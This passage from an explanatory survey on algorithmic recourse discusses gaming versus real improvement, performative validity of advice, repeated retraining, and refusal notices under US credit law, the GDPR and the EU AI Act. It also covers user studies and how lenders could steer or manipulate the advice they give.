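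König and colleagues conclude that people who follow advice aimed at the prediction, Ŷ, are unlikely to get the result they want from other models. The Covid data are an exception, since 99 per cent of people who gamed the original model also passed the others. Models trained on the same kind of data usually learn the same link between symptoms and infection, so they can be gamed in the same way.

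The subgroup version did worse on the Covid data. With a target of improvement in 95 per cent of cases, it achieved 90, and with a target of 75 per cent it achieved only 61. A subgroup includes people whose outcome was already good, whereas the people who ask for advice are those the model has refused. All these tests used the correct causal model, which a real adviser would not have.

### When people who follow the advice change the next model

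The previous section treated changes in the bank's model as coming from outside, but the advice itself can also lead to a model being changed. If many visitors take cough drops, the hospital's new records will include many infected people without symptoms. König and colleagues refitted the hospital's model to 2,000 old records and 2,000 records of people who had followed the advice. The new model admits only vaccinated people without symptoms. At the example's rates, about 13 per cent of the people who took cough drops are vaccinated, so the hospital would refuse the other 87 per cent next time.

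König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) study this feedback in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*. They call a method of giving advice performatively valid if the best refitted model still accepts everyone whose features the original model would have accepted. This must hold whatever share of the new data comes from people who followed the advice.

In the loan example, people in the bank's old records with a salary of 75,000 and savings of 30,000 have a Y of 225,000, which exactly meets the threshold. People who borrowed the last 5,000 of those savings have the same recorded features but a Y of 200,000. Once the data include any of these borrowers, the average Y for these features falls below the threshold, and an accurate new model refuses everyone who has them. People who reach a salary of 85,000 and savings of 28,000 through a raise have a Y of 225,000, as the old model predicts,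 so the bank has no reason to change the model because of their records.

König and colleagues prove that, if there are no hidden common causes, advice can become invalid in only two ways. One is that the recommended action changes an effect of Y, as with cough drops. The other is that the decision or the advice depends on an effect of Y, even if the recommended action changes a cause of Y.

They show with a hiring example how an action can improve only the prediction. Half of the applicants have a degree. Whether an applicant is qualified depends on having a degree and on autonomy, which nobody measures and which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Applicants with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and those without one if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among people without one, only the qualified are.

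The employer's model accepts anyone whose chance of being qualified is at least 50 per cent. It therefore accepts everyone with a degree, since 55 per cent of them are qualified, and everyone without a degree who is active on GitHub. The recommended recourse for everyone else is to get a degree. They all have an autonomy below 0.55, so after graduating only 0.10/0.55 = 18 per cent of them are qualified. In the data they look exactly like the other graduates. Once they make up more than about 14 per cent of all graduates, the share of graduates who are qualified falls below 50 per cent, and a model retrained on that data rejects every graduate, including those who had a degree before the advice was given.

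König and colleagues give two conditions under which advice to act only on causes stays valid, even if the decision depends on effects:

- The noise in Y and in its effects takes new values before the person reapplies. A person's old effects then contain no information about their new outcome.
- The noise stays the same, and the person's new features reveal as much about it as the old ones did. This holds when the effects are linear and the noise is additive. It fails in the hiring example because GitHub activity stops revealing autonomy once someone has a degree.

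Neither condition makes it safe to act on effects. Suppose staff on a closed psychiatric ward use a long-term score and a short questionnaire about a patient's mood that day to decide whether the patient can safely spend the day outside. Higher values mean lower risk. The patient's real state is the long-term score plus that day's noise, and the questionnaire adds further noise. A patient with a long-term score of −1 can reach the threshold, a 50 per cent chance of being safe, by giving answers that score 1. But if patients adjust their answers to fit, only the long-term score is informative, and the chance is 16 per cent. When such patients enter the data, the new model refuses everyone at this point on the old boundary.

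König and colleagues ran experiments on five sets of invented equations and one set fitted to college records, for predicting first-year grades. Each set included one cause and one effect of Y. They made the effect easier to change than the cause, so that advice aimed at Ŷ would target the effect, and refitted each model to data in which a third of the records came from people who had followed the advice.

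The acceptance rate of people who followed advice aimed at the real outcome, Y, did not change in any setting. When individualized causal recourse aimed at the prediction, Ŷ, acceptance fell by 81 percentage points in the college data and by 85 to 98 points in four of the invented settings. In the remaining setting it fell by 16 points, and by 1 point when the advice used subgroup averages. Acting on effects of Y therefore doesn't always lead to a second refusal, but acceptance fell sharply in most of these tests.

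### Retraining until the model settles

If the advice changes the data and the data change the model, the bank may have to refit repeatedly. Avasarala and colleagues ask whether this process settles down. In their model, the lender publishes a linear formula with weights w, and each applicant takes the action a that maximises

w·(x + Δx(a)) − c(a)/κ,

where Δx(a) is the change in all the features, including side effects, and c(a) is the cost, which grows with the square of the action. The number κ sets how strongly people respond, since a large κ makes every action easier. The action also changes the real outcome, by an amount that depends on which features cause it.

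When each feature has its own separate cost, the applicant's best action is to change each feature by κ/2 times its total effect on the score, divided by its cost weight. The applicant's own features don't appear in this formula, so everyone makes the same change.

The lender then refits its weights to the new data, applicants respond to the new weights, and so on. A model is performatively stable if refitting it to the data it brings about gives the same model. A stable model isn't necessarily the one with the lowest error on the data it brings about, but Avasarala and colleagues prove that the two are close when responses are weak.

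Strong responses can prevent repeated refitting from reaching a stable result. Suppose a single feature with mean zero and variance one is an effect of Y, and the best weight on the original data is 1. If everyone raises the feature by k·w in response to a weight w, while Y stays the same, the next fit gives a weight of 1/(1 + k²w²). With k = 1, repeated refitting settles at about 0.68. With k = 3, it eventually alternates between about 0.87 and 0.13, because a high weight makes people raise the feature a lot, which lowers the next weight. People then hardly respond, and the following fit raises the weight again. If the weight moves only a little at each round, it doesn't overshoot, and with k = 3 it settles at about 0.40.

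Avasarala and colleagues analyse both procedures, full refitting and small steps. They prove that full refitting converges to a stable model if

κ < m/(β·Λ),

where m and β describe the shape of the lender's loss function and Λ grows with the strength of the causal effects and the ease of acting. With the values they estimated from their data, this guarantees convergence only for κ up to about 0.00000001, at which people hardly respond at all. The proof has to allow for the worst case, and convergence in the tests went far beyond this limit.

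They ran these tests on the simulated loan data with seven features and on records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, condensed to six features. On the Taiwan data, full refitting settled within a few rounds at every κ they tried. On the loan data, it settled quickly for small values of κ but not at 5, 10 or 15. Small steps steadily reduced the changes between rounds on both datasets, although some runs reached the limit on rounds before they had fully settled. The stable model's advantage over one fitted once to the original data grew as κ rose, and the stable model stayed close to the best model found by a long random search.

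The Taiwan records show whether clients defaulted, but the researchers replaced this outcome with the scores of a logistic regression on the same features, so the data can't show how an action affects repayment. The tests measure prediction error and the size of people's actions, not how many applicants become better able to repay.

How applicants respond also matters. If they all shift by the same amount and the lender minimises squared error, refitting a linear formula with an adjustable constant would change only the constant, not the weights. The weights change in this model because the lender's formula has no such constant. Real applicants would respond differently from one another, and those the bank had already approved might not respond.

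### Whether a reversed decision is enough

One can object that a refused person is owed a reversed decision whether or not Y improves. Ustun and colleagues define recourse only in terms of the model's decision. The bank chose the model and its inputs, so if a borrowed 5,000 dollars satisfies the bank's rule, the applicant has met it. An adviser who knows this but recommends getting a raise is asking the applicant to work harder for the bank's benefit. In 2021, König and colleagues considered a version of this objection, that explanations should be as faithful to the model as possible and should therefore reveal that people can game it.

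They reply that explanations serve two purposes. Someone who wants to check or contest a decision should get a full account of the model on request, including the inputs that people can game. Someone who wants to know what to do should get advice that improves Y, and the decision-maker should guarantee the result only for that advice. If the model could predict accurately from causes alone, the two explanations would be the same.

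König and colleagues added another argument in 2022. If a bank promises to honour advice that doesn't improve Y, it commits itself to wrong decisions. If it makes no promise, the applicant may follow the advice and still be refused under the next model, whereas any accurate model will reflect a real improvement. This argument is strongest for slow actions, because the model may be refitted before they take effect. Cough drops work within an hour, long before the hospital refits its model, and a borrowed deposit could work within days. The case against recommending such quick actions then rests on the harm that follows, to other people in the hospital or to a borrower who can't keep up the repayments.

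The objection is most convincing for people the model refused by mistake. In the hospital example, 5 per cent of the refused visitors do not have Covid. They have nothing to improve, and cough drops would get them the correct decision. They need a way to prove the model wrong, in this case a test certificate.

König and colleagues accept that gaming a model can be justified when the model performs a morally questionable task. In their example, an event's organisers turn someone away because a model associates the person's country of origin with Covid. Advice to get vaccinated would not challenge the use of country of origin, so they suggest also telling the person that the model would have predicted a lower risk for someone from another country. In hiring, it may be unclear what the real outcome Y is, and advice to improve it then depends on the employer's idea of a good employee.

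Improving the real outcome doesn't guarantee acceptance when only a limited number of people can be accepted. If a bank can make only a hundred loans, every applicant who becomes better able to repay makes the competition harder. The bank may then raise its threshold and refuse some people who improved exactly as it advised.

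## Using recourse for people affected by automated decisions

Researchers tested the methods in the earlier sections on simulated people or existing datasets, and nobody in those tests received advice and tried to follow it. Real applicants mostly receive simpler explanations, and in credit the law largely determines what these contain.

### What refused applicants receive

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a US lender that refuses our applicant to give them its reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a similar list of factors when a company refuses someone credit or a job because of their credit history. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) compare these notices with counterfactual explanations in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. A notice usually gives up to four reasons, such as "length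 of employment". The lender has to give its actual reasons, including every principal one, but it doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had moved too recently.

Regulation B doesn't define a principal reason precisely, but its official interpretation suggests two ways to find one. Both pick out the features on which the applicant scored furthest below average. One method uses the average of applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average of all applicants.

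In the loan example, salary gives the applicant 75,000 points and savings give 5 × 25,000 = 125,000. The population averages are 100,000 and 150,000 points, so the applicant is 25,000 behind on each and this comparison doesn't rank the two features. If salaries are normally distributed, people who score exactly 225,000 earn about 90,200 on average and have savings of about 27,000. Compared with them, the applicant is 15,200 points behind on salary and 9,800 behind on savings, so the bank could send a notice that gives insufficient income as the main reason. The applicant would not learn that a salary of 85,000 or another 5,000 in savings would be enough.

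Barocas and colleagues explain that principal reasons and counterfactual explanations differ because they serve different purposes. Principal reasons justify the decision, so they should include any serious factor against the applicant, even one that nobody can change. A counterfactual explanation is meant to guide action, so it identifies what would be easiest to change. An applicant refused mainly because of a past bankruptcy needs the principal reasons to understand or contest the decision, and a counterfactual explanation to plan what to do next.

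Lenders often choose the reasons they give using methods that score how much each feature contributed to the prediction. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) shows that these reasons can include features that would not bring approval if the applicant changed them. It proposes scoring each feature by the probability that changing it would lead to the desired prediction. Suppose our applicant could add any amount up to 20,000 dollars to their savings, with every amount equally likely. Adding more than 5,000 dollars brings approval, so savings would score 75 per cent. A past bankruptcy would score zero because the applicant cannot change it.

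Consumers can also use credit score simulators to explore the effect of changes. Barocas and colleagues cite one from Credit Karma, a US personal finance company. A simulator is closer to recourse than a list of reasons, because people can try out the changes they are willing to make. It provides causal recourse only if it includes the side effects of those changes. For example, someone who simulates paying off a credit card may plan to use their savings, and a lender that looks at savings would then see a smaller balance. A better credit score also doesn't guarantee a loan, since the lender applies its own rule.

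### Hiring, public benefits and health

The hiring and hospital examples in the previous section are simulations. Real cases suggest that many people first need something other than a plan of action. *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, 2020) mentions a recruitment tool that favoured applicants who were called Jared or had played lacrosse in high school. A recourse program could correctly report that changing one's name would help, but the employer should replace the tool.

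Recourse is different from appeal. A person who is refused on the basis of correct data has to change something to get a different decision. But if the refusal rests on a mistake, such as a record of a default on a loan that the person repaid in full, the person needs the institution to correct the record. For example, an insurer might refuse to pay for a treatment because it is wrongly labelled "non-routine". No change in the patient's behaviour would help, and a patient who is on morphine and can concentrate for only a few hours a day would need family or friends to get the label corrected.

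If a public benefits agency refuses a family because its records overstate their income, advising them to earn less would be absurd, and a causal model fitted to the wrong records would not reveal the mistake. Even when the records are right, reducing one's income to qualify for support is usually bad advice. A quick way to correct records is therefore more useful to a benefits agency than a search for the intervention that requires the least effort.

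### What US law requires

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, used to publish guidance on how the notice rules apply to algorithms. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with credit decisions based on complex algorithms. In a second circular (2023), the CFPB said that lenders using artificial intelligence may not rely on the sample reasons in Regulation B when those reasons are inaccurate or too general.

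The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. This removed the agency's interpretation but did not change the Act or Regulation B, so a lender that uses a neural network still has to give its actual reasons.

None of this amounts to recourse. A lender can comply with Regulation B without telling applicants how much would have to change, and the regulation doesn't require the lender to approve someone who returns after addressing every listed reason. A notice can still help people find mistakes, since an applicant who reads "bankruptcy" and has never been bankrupt knows what to dispute.

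### What EU law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. If the GDPR allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), the EU Court of Justice held that a German credit agency itself makes an automated decision when it calculates a score that a lender relies on heavily. Otherwise the agency could have replied that it only calculates scores, and the lender might have been unable to explain them.

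The GDPR also gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) argues that the relevant articles give people rights to information but no substantive right to a detailed explanation. The Court went further in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that giving them a complex formula would not be enough. It added that it could be sufficient to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result.

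The Court's suggestion closely resembles a counterfactual explanation and has the same weakness when used as advice. Our bank could truthfully tell the applicant that a salary of 100,000 would have changed the decision, although 85,000 would be enough once the applicant's savings rose too.

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to explanation, and the European Commission's *Article 86* page gives the current text. People can get a clear and meaningful explanation from an organisation that bases a decision on a high-risk AI system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article applies to most of the uses listed in Annex III to the Act, which include credit scoring, recruitment, eligibility for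 public benefits, and pricing of health insurance. It doesn't require the organisation to recommend an action, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

As of December 2026, the right has no practical effect. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). But under a 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. Until those rules apply, no system counts as high-risk, as the Commission explained in slides on the proposal, which the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025) reproduces. Article 86 therefore does not yet bind anyone.

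If a high-risk system was already in use before the rules apply, the amended Act covers it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that keeps the same credit model could therefore remain exempt after 2027. Systems intended for public authorities, including those used for benefits decisions, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people can't challenge unfair or mistaken decisions without an explanation.

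### How people respond to recourse advice

A legal right to an explanation helps only if people can use what they receive. Budde and colleagues summarise earlier user studies, which found that people generally see counterfactual explanations as easier to act on than lists of important features, especially after an unfavourable decision. But a counterfactual that doesn't suit the person may be worse than such a list. People also prefer plans tailored to them over generic ones, and they are more satisfied when they can state their preferences.

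Wang and colleagues built GAM Coach, an interface in which people develop, step by step, a plan for changing the outcome. It uses integer programming to find changes that would reverse a decision, and users can ask what would happen if they changed something else. *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) reports that participants in an evaluation liked controlling the recommendations but were occasionally confused by counterintuitive plans.

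The name refers to generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. A curve can rise and then fall, so a plan that is correct for the model can involve reducing something that most people would expect to help them. An interface can show this to people, but the plan still won't be sensible. Barocas and colleagues discuss constraints that make a model monotonic, meaning that more of a feature always moves the prediction in the same direction. These constraints would prevent such plans, but they sometimes make the model less accurate.

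These studies measured what people thought of the advice. People may like and understand a plan to raise their salary but be unable to carry it out, for example because they lack the time. To find out whether advice works, an institution would have to follow people from the refusal to their next application. Barocas and colleagues recommend collecting such long-term records, starting with the paths that led earlier applicants to approval. They also recommend asking people how they deal with decisions about them. Records of successful paths can mislead, because they leave out people who never reapplied, and a path that worked for someone with rich parents may not work for others.

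### The hidden assumptions

Barocas and colleagues argue that explanations that highlight a few features depend on assumptions that often fail, including the assumption that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action. For example, an applicant might be able to get a loan by earning 5,000 dollars more or by staying in their job for another six months. If getting a raise would take six months of gruelling work, the advice to earn more is pointless, because waiting would have been enough. For an applicant who needs the money now and can move to a better-paid job at once, earning more is the useful advice, but changing jobs resets their length of employment to zero.

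An explanation can also mislead people by leaving out features that affect the decision. An applicant told only to earn more and owe less may change careers to do so, not knowing that the lender also counts time in the current job. The advice was correct if everything else stayed the same, but the lender didn't tell the applicant which other features to keep unchanged.

Comparing changes in different features is another weak point. Lenders commonly scale each feature by how much it varies in their own data. One lender might treat 5,000 dollars of income as equivalent to a year of employment, while a competitor with different customers might use 10,000 dollars. They would give the same applicant different advice, and neither figure measures how hard the changes would be for that applicant.

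The model also doesn't account for the rest of a person's life. Someone who plans to change jobs for better health insurance shouldn't stay in their current job to qualify for a loan. A higher income has benefits beyond the loan, so a person might reasonably prefer a raise even if they could reach the threshold sooner by saving more.

Finally, many explanations assume that a model is stable and monotonic and gives a yes-or-no answer. A model might score people with two to four years in their job higher than people with five or more. Someone who follows advice to stay in their job longer could then reach five years and get a lower score. Lenders also set interest rates, and qualifying for a low rate may require different changes from qualifying for a high one.

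A causal model addresses some of these objections. It can show that a new job changes both income and length of employment, and which features, though not mentioned in the advice, would undo it if they changed. If the model includes how long each effect takes, it can also be used to compare getting a raise with waiting. But the applicant has to say what they would give up for a loan and which interest rate they would accept.

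### Advice, privacy and trade secrets

Asking applicants about their circumstances leads to what Barocas and colleagues call an autonomy paradox. Lenders give explanations to restore some control to the people they refuse. To make the advice useful, a lender would need to know whether an applicant is ill, has a new baby or wants to go back to university. Collecting this information takes away some of the privacy people need to control their own lives, and the lender could use it against the applicant in the next decision.

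People give lawyers this kind of information without feeling less free. But Barocas and colleagues point out that lawyers, unlike lenders, have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the client's interest. They suggest considering a similar duty for institutions that explain their decisions. The objection is weaker for hard constraints that applicants set themselves, because they can mark a feature as impossible to change without giving the reason.

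Offering several options and letting the applicant choose would avoid many of the questions. Wachter and colleagues suggested giving a varied set of counterfactuals and combining changes, such as income with career, so that they describe a realistic situation. But each extra answer reveals more of the model. In our two-feature example, suppose the applicant learns that a salary of 100,000 or savings of 30,000 would have been enough, with the other feature unchanged. If they also know that the formula is linear, they can work out the whole rule from these two answers, since a dollar of savings must count five times as much as a dollar of salary and the threshold must be 225,000.

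Real models have many more features, so reconstructing one would take more answers. Barocas and colleagues expect that companies worried about trade secrets and gaming will limit what applicants can explore. Gaming is less of a concern with a model that uses only causes of repayment.

### The case for recourse

Despite these difficulties, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that institutions should do more than give reasons and leave planning to the applicant, because people need to be able to reverse unfavourable decisions to plan their lives. For example, someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a better job, and the job to support a family. Such a plan makes little sense if a refusal can stop it at any point and the person knows of no way to get past it.

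One argument for recourse uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of a robust good, which delivers a benefit in many possible situations, not only the actual one. A friend, for example, would help if things went badly, and knowing this is valuable even when nothing goes wrong. Similarly, people who know they could reverse a refusal can plan with confidence even if no one ever refuses them. For readers who base ethics on duties instead of benefits, a parallel argument is based on human dignity, which includes the ability to choose goals and direct one's own life.

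On this view, refused people in general must have an effective action available that they can understand and have the resources to take. Offering such an action to one person isn't enough, so the institution's method needs high coverage as well as high validity.

Recourse matters most to people with little margin for error, for whom one refusal can lead to another. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano cite a New Jersey study in which 42 per cent of people with suspended driving licences reported losing their jobs, and 45 per cent of those who lost their jobs could not find new ones.

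Venkatasubramanian and Alfano consider an objection based on the same fact. The people who most need recourse have the least time and money to pursue it, and advising them individually may distract from the conditions that make a single refusal so damaging. The advice may also invite blame, since anyone who doesn't follow it seems to have chosen the result. They reply that society can work on both problems, and that recourse already exists for the well-off, who can pay a lawyer or call in a favour. Their proposal would spread it more evenly.

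This reply answers the worry about distraction better than the worry about blame. For blame, they propose a limit on how burdensome a recommended action can be. If even the least burdensome action exceeds the limit, the institution should describe it and say it is probably too burdensome, without recommending it. The institution would then tell the woman in the income case study whom the search advised to work 92 hours a week that she has no reasonable option. Counting these cases would also show where the problem lies in the system rather than in the applicants.

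Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also criticise methods that treat each decision separately. In their example, research universities advise a rejected academic to publish more, while teaching colleges advise the same person to stop publishing and teach instead. Each piece of advice is correct, but the academic cannot follow both. A bank, a landlord and an employer could give one person conflicting advice in the same way, and no institution's causal model would show the conflict, because each model includes only that institution's own decision.

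### How an institution could steer people

An institution that chooses which advice to give can choose advice that benefits itself. Barocas and colleagues give the example of interest rates. Suppose our bank offers loans at 12 per cent to people who score 225,000 and at 8 per cent to people who score 250,000. The applicant needs a salary of 85,000 for the first loan and 95,000 for the second. If the bank mentions only the first, the applicant may not know that the second exists. On 20,000 dollars over five years, the higher rate costs about 2,400 dollars more. The bank's advice is true, feasible and easy to follow, but it is also the most profitable advice for the bank.

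The choice of cost function gives a bank similar freedom. For our applicant, saving more is the smaller change in dollars, but a raise is the smaller change as a percentage. A bank that wants deposits can measure changes in dollars and recommend its own savings account. An outsider who checks the advice will find that it minimises an ordinary cost function.

Advice can also conceal why the bank refused someone. If a model gives weight to race, or to a close proxy for it, a search for the easiest changes will never list it, because nobody can change it. Barocas and colleagues warn that applicants may then believe the refusal depended on things they control, when a list of the principal reasons might have led them to complain of discrimination. Institutions should therefore give advice in addition to their reasons, not instead of them.

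*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) shows how a lender could hide unequal recourse from an auditor. Many programs search for a counterfactual in small steps from the person's recorded features, and a slightly different starting point can lead to a much easier change. A lender could train its model so that this happens for only one group. An auditor who starts from the recorded features would find that recourse takes similar effort for both groups, but the lender could then shift the starting point slightly for members of the favoured group and give them the easier advice. An audit should therefore test several nearby starting points, or use an exhaustive search where the model allows one.

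An institution can also influence the advice through its choice of causal model, because two models can fit the same records and support different advice. A bank that prefers applicants to save could assume that salary has little effect on savings, which would make a raise look less useful than it is. An auditor would need the causal graph and the estimated equations, as well as the prediction model, to detect this.

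### What to record, disclose and honour

An institution that gives recourse advice should keep enough information to check that advice later. It should record people's features before and after they act, which Plečko and colleagues' estimates require, and the action it recommended, as König and colleagues propose. It should also record how many people have no action within Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's limit on how burdensome an action can be.

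What the applicant receives should include the following:

- **Reasons and a way to appeal.** Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suggest wording that tells people whom to contact if they already meet the stated conditions, and otherwise what to change.
- **The method behind the advice.** Barocas and colleagues call this the absolute minimum and want the law to require it. For causal advice, it would include the assumed side effects and how the institution measured cost.
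- **What must stay the same.** Their example of the career change shows why. Our applicant should hear that the advice depends on savings reaching 28,000.
- **The result on offer.** If the advice leads to a loan at 12 per cent, the bank should give that rate and explain what a lower one would take.
- **An expiry date.** Venkatasubramanian and Alfano want advice to stay valid indefinitely or to come with a clear end date, and independent advisers who can't guarantee the result to warn that the rules may change.

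Honouring the advice is the most demanding part. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues wanted the law to treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise, even if the model changes in the meantime. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano offer two legal principles as guides. Under the US ban on retroactive criminal laws, a later rule can't disadvantage someone who acted under an earlier one. European law goes further and applies the milder rule, a principle called *lex mitior*.

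Suppose the bank raises its threshold to 235,000 while our applicant is looking for better-paid work. Under either principle, the applicant still gets the loan before the expiry date with a salary of 85,000 and savings of 28,000. If the bank instead lowers the threshold to 215,000, the applicant can stop at a salary of 81,000 under the milder principle.

This promise covers changes in the bank's rule but not every change in the applicant's life. If the applicant reaches a salary of 85,000 but their savings haven't risen, the bank would refuse them even under the old rule. Whether this refusal breaks the promise depends on what the bank wrote. If it advised only a salary, the applicant has done everything it asked, and the bank should bear the cost of its mistaken forecast, perhaps by offering a smaller loan that the applicant can afford. If it gave figures for both salary and savings, the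 applicant knows to save more before reapplying.

König and colleagues would guarantee only advice that improves the real outcome. A bank that follows their proposal has to check that its advice does so before sending it, because applicants can't recover the effort they put into acting on it.
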